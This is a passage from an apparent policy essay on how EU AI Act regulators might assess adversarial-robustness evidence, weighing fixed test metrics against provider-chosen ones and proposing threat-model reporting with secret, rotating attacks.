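The clinic can also draw on the skin or change the lighting, which a perturbation budget of 8/255 doesn't cover. A regulator should reject either kind of evidence if the provider offers it as proof of protection against everything a clinic might do. The AI Act gives the regulator good grounds for this because it requires the provider to explain in the technical documentation why its metrics suit the system.

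### Whether the law should fix a metric

The best argument for a fixed metric is that providers who choose their own test can choose an easy one. For example, the network described earlier, which was trained on one-step attacks, would have done well on a one-step test, although its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. A fixed test would also let buyers compare products and spare small companies the cost of designing their own tests. Without a fixed test, authorities in different member states may judge the same evidence differently. The Digital Omnibus warns that interpretations could diverge if standards and guidance don't arrive in time.

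The usual objection is that one metric can't suit every system. An $\ell_\infty$ budget, for example, makes sense for image files but not for a credit application, where an attacker can change his stated income but not his date of birth. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that the range of techniques and uses makes it inherently difficult to find criteria that are both general and useful. It proposes setting some principles for all systems, such as the main categories of information providers must give.

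Fixed tests also go out of date. If legislators had chosen a standard attack in 2017, developers could have passed it for years with defences that hid the gradient. Once the law specifies a test, companies have a reason to build for that test alone. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software recognized the official laboratory test and reduced emissions only during the test. In 2017, the EU began to add tests on public roads, where the route and traffic vary.

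The same approach would suit AI. The law could set what every system's report must include, such as the threat model, the number of inputs and attempts, and the results of at least one adaptive attack by someone outside the company. Regulators in each sector could set pass marks where they know how much harm an error causes. They could also require a minimum set of standard attacks, as long as they keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly.
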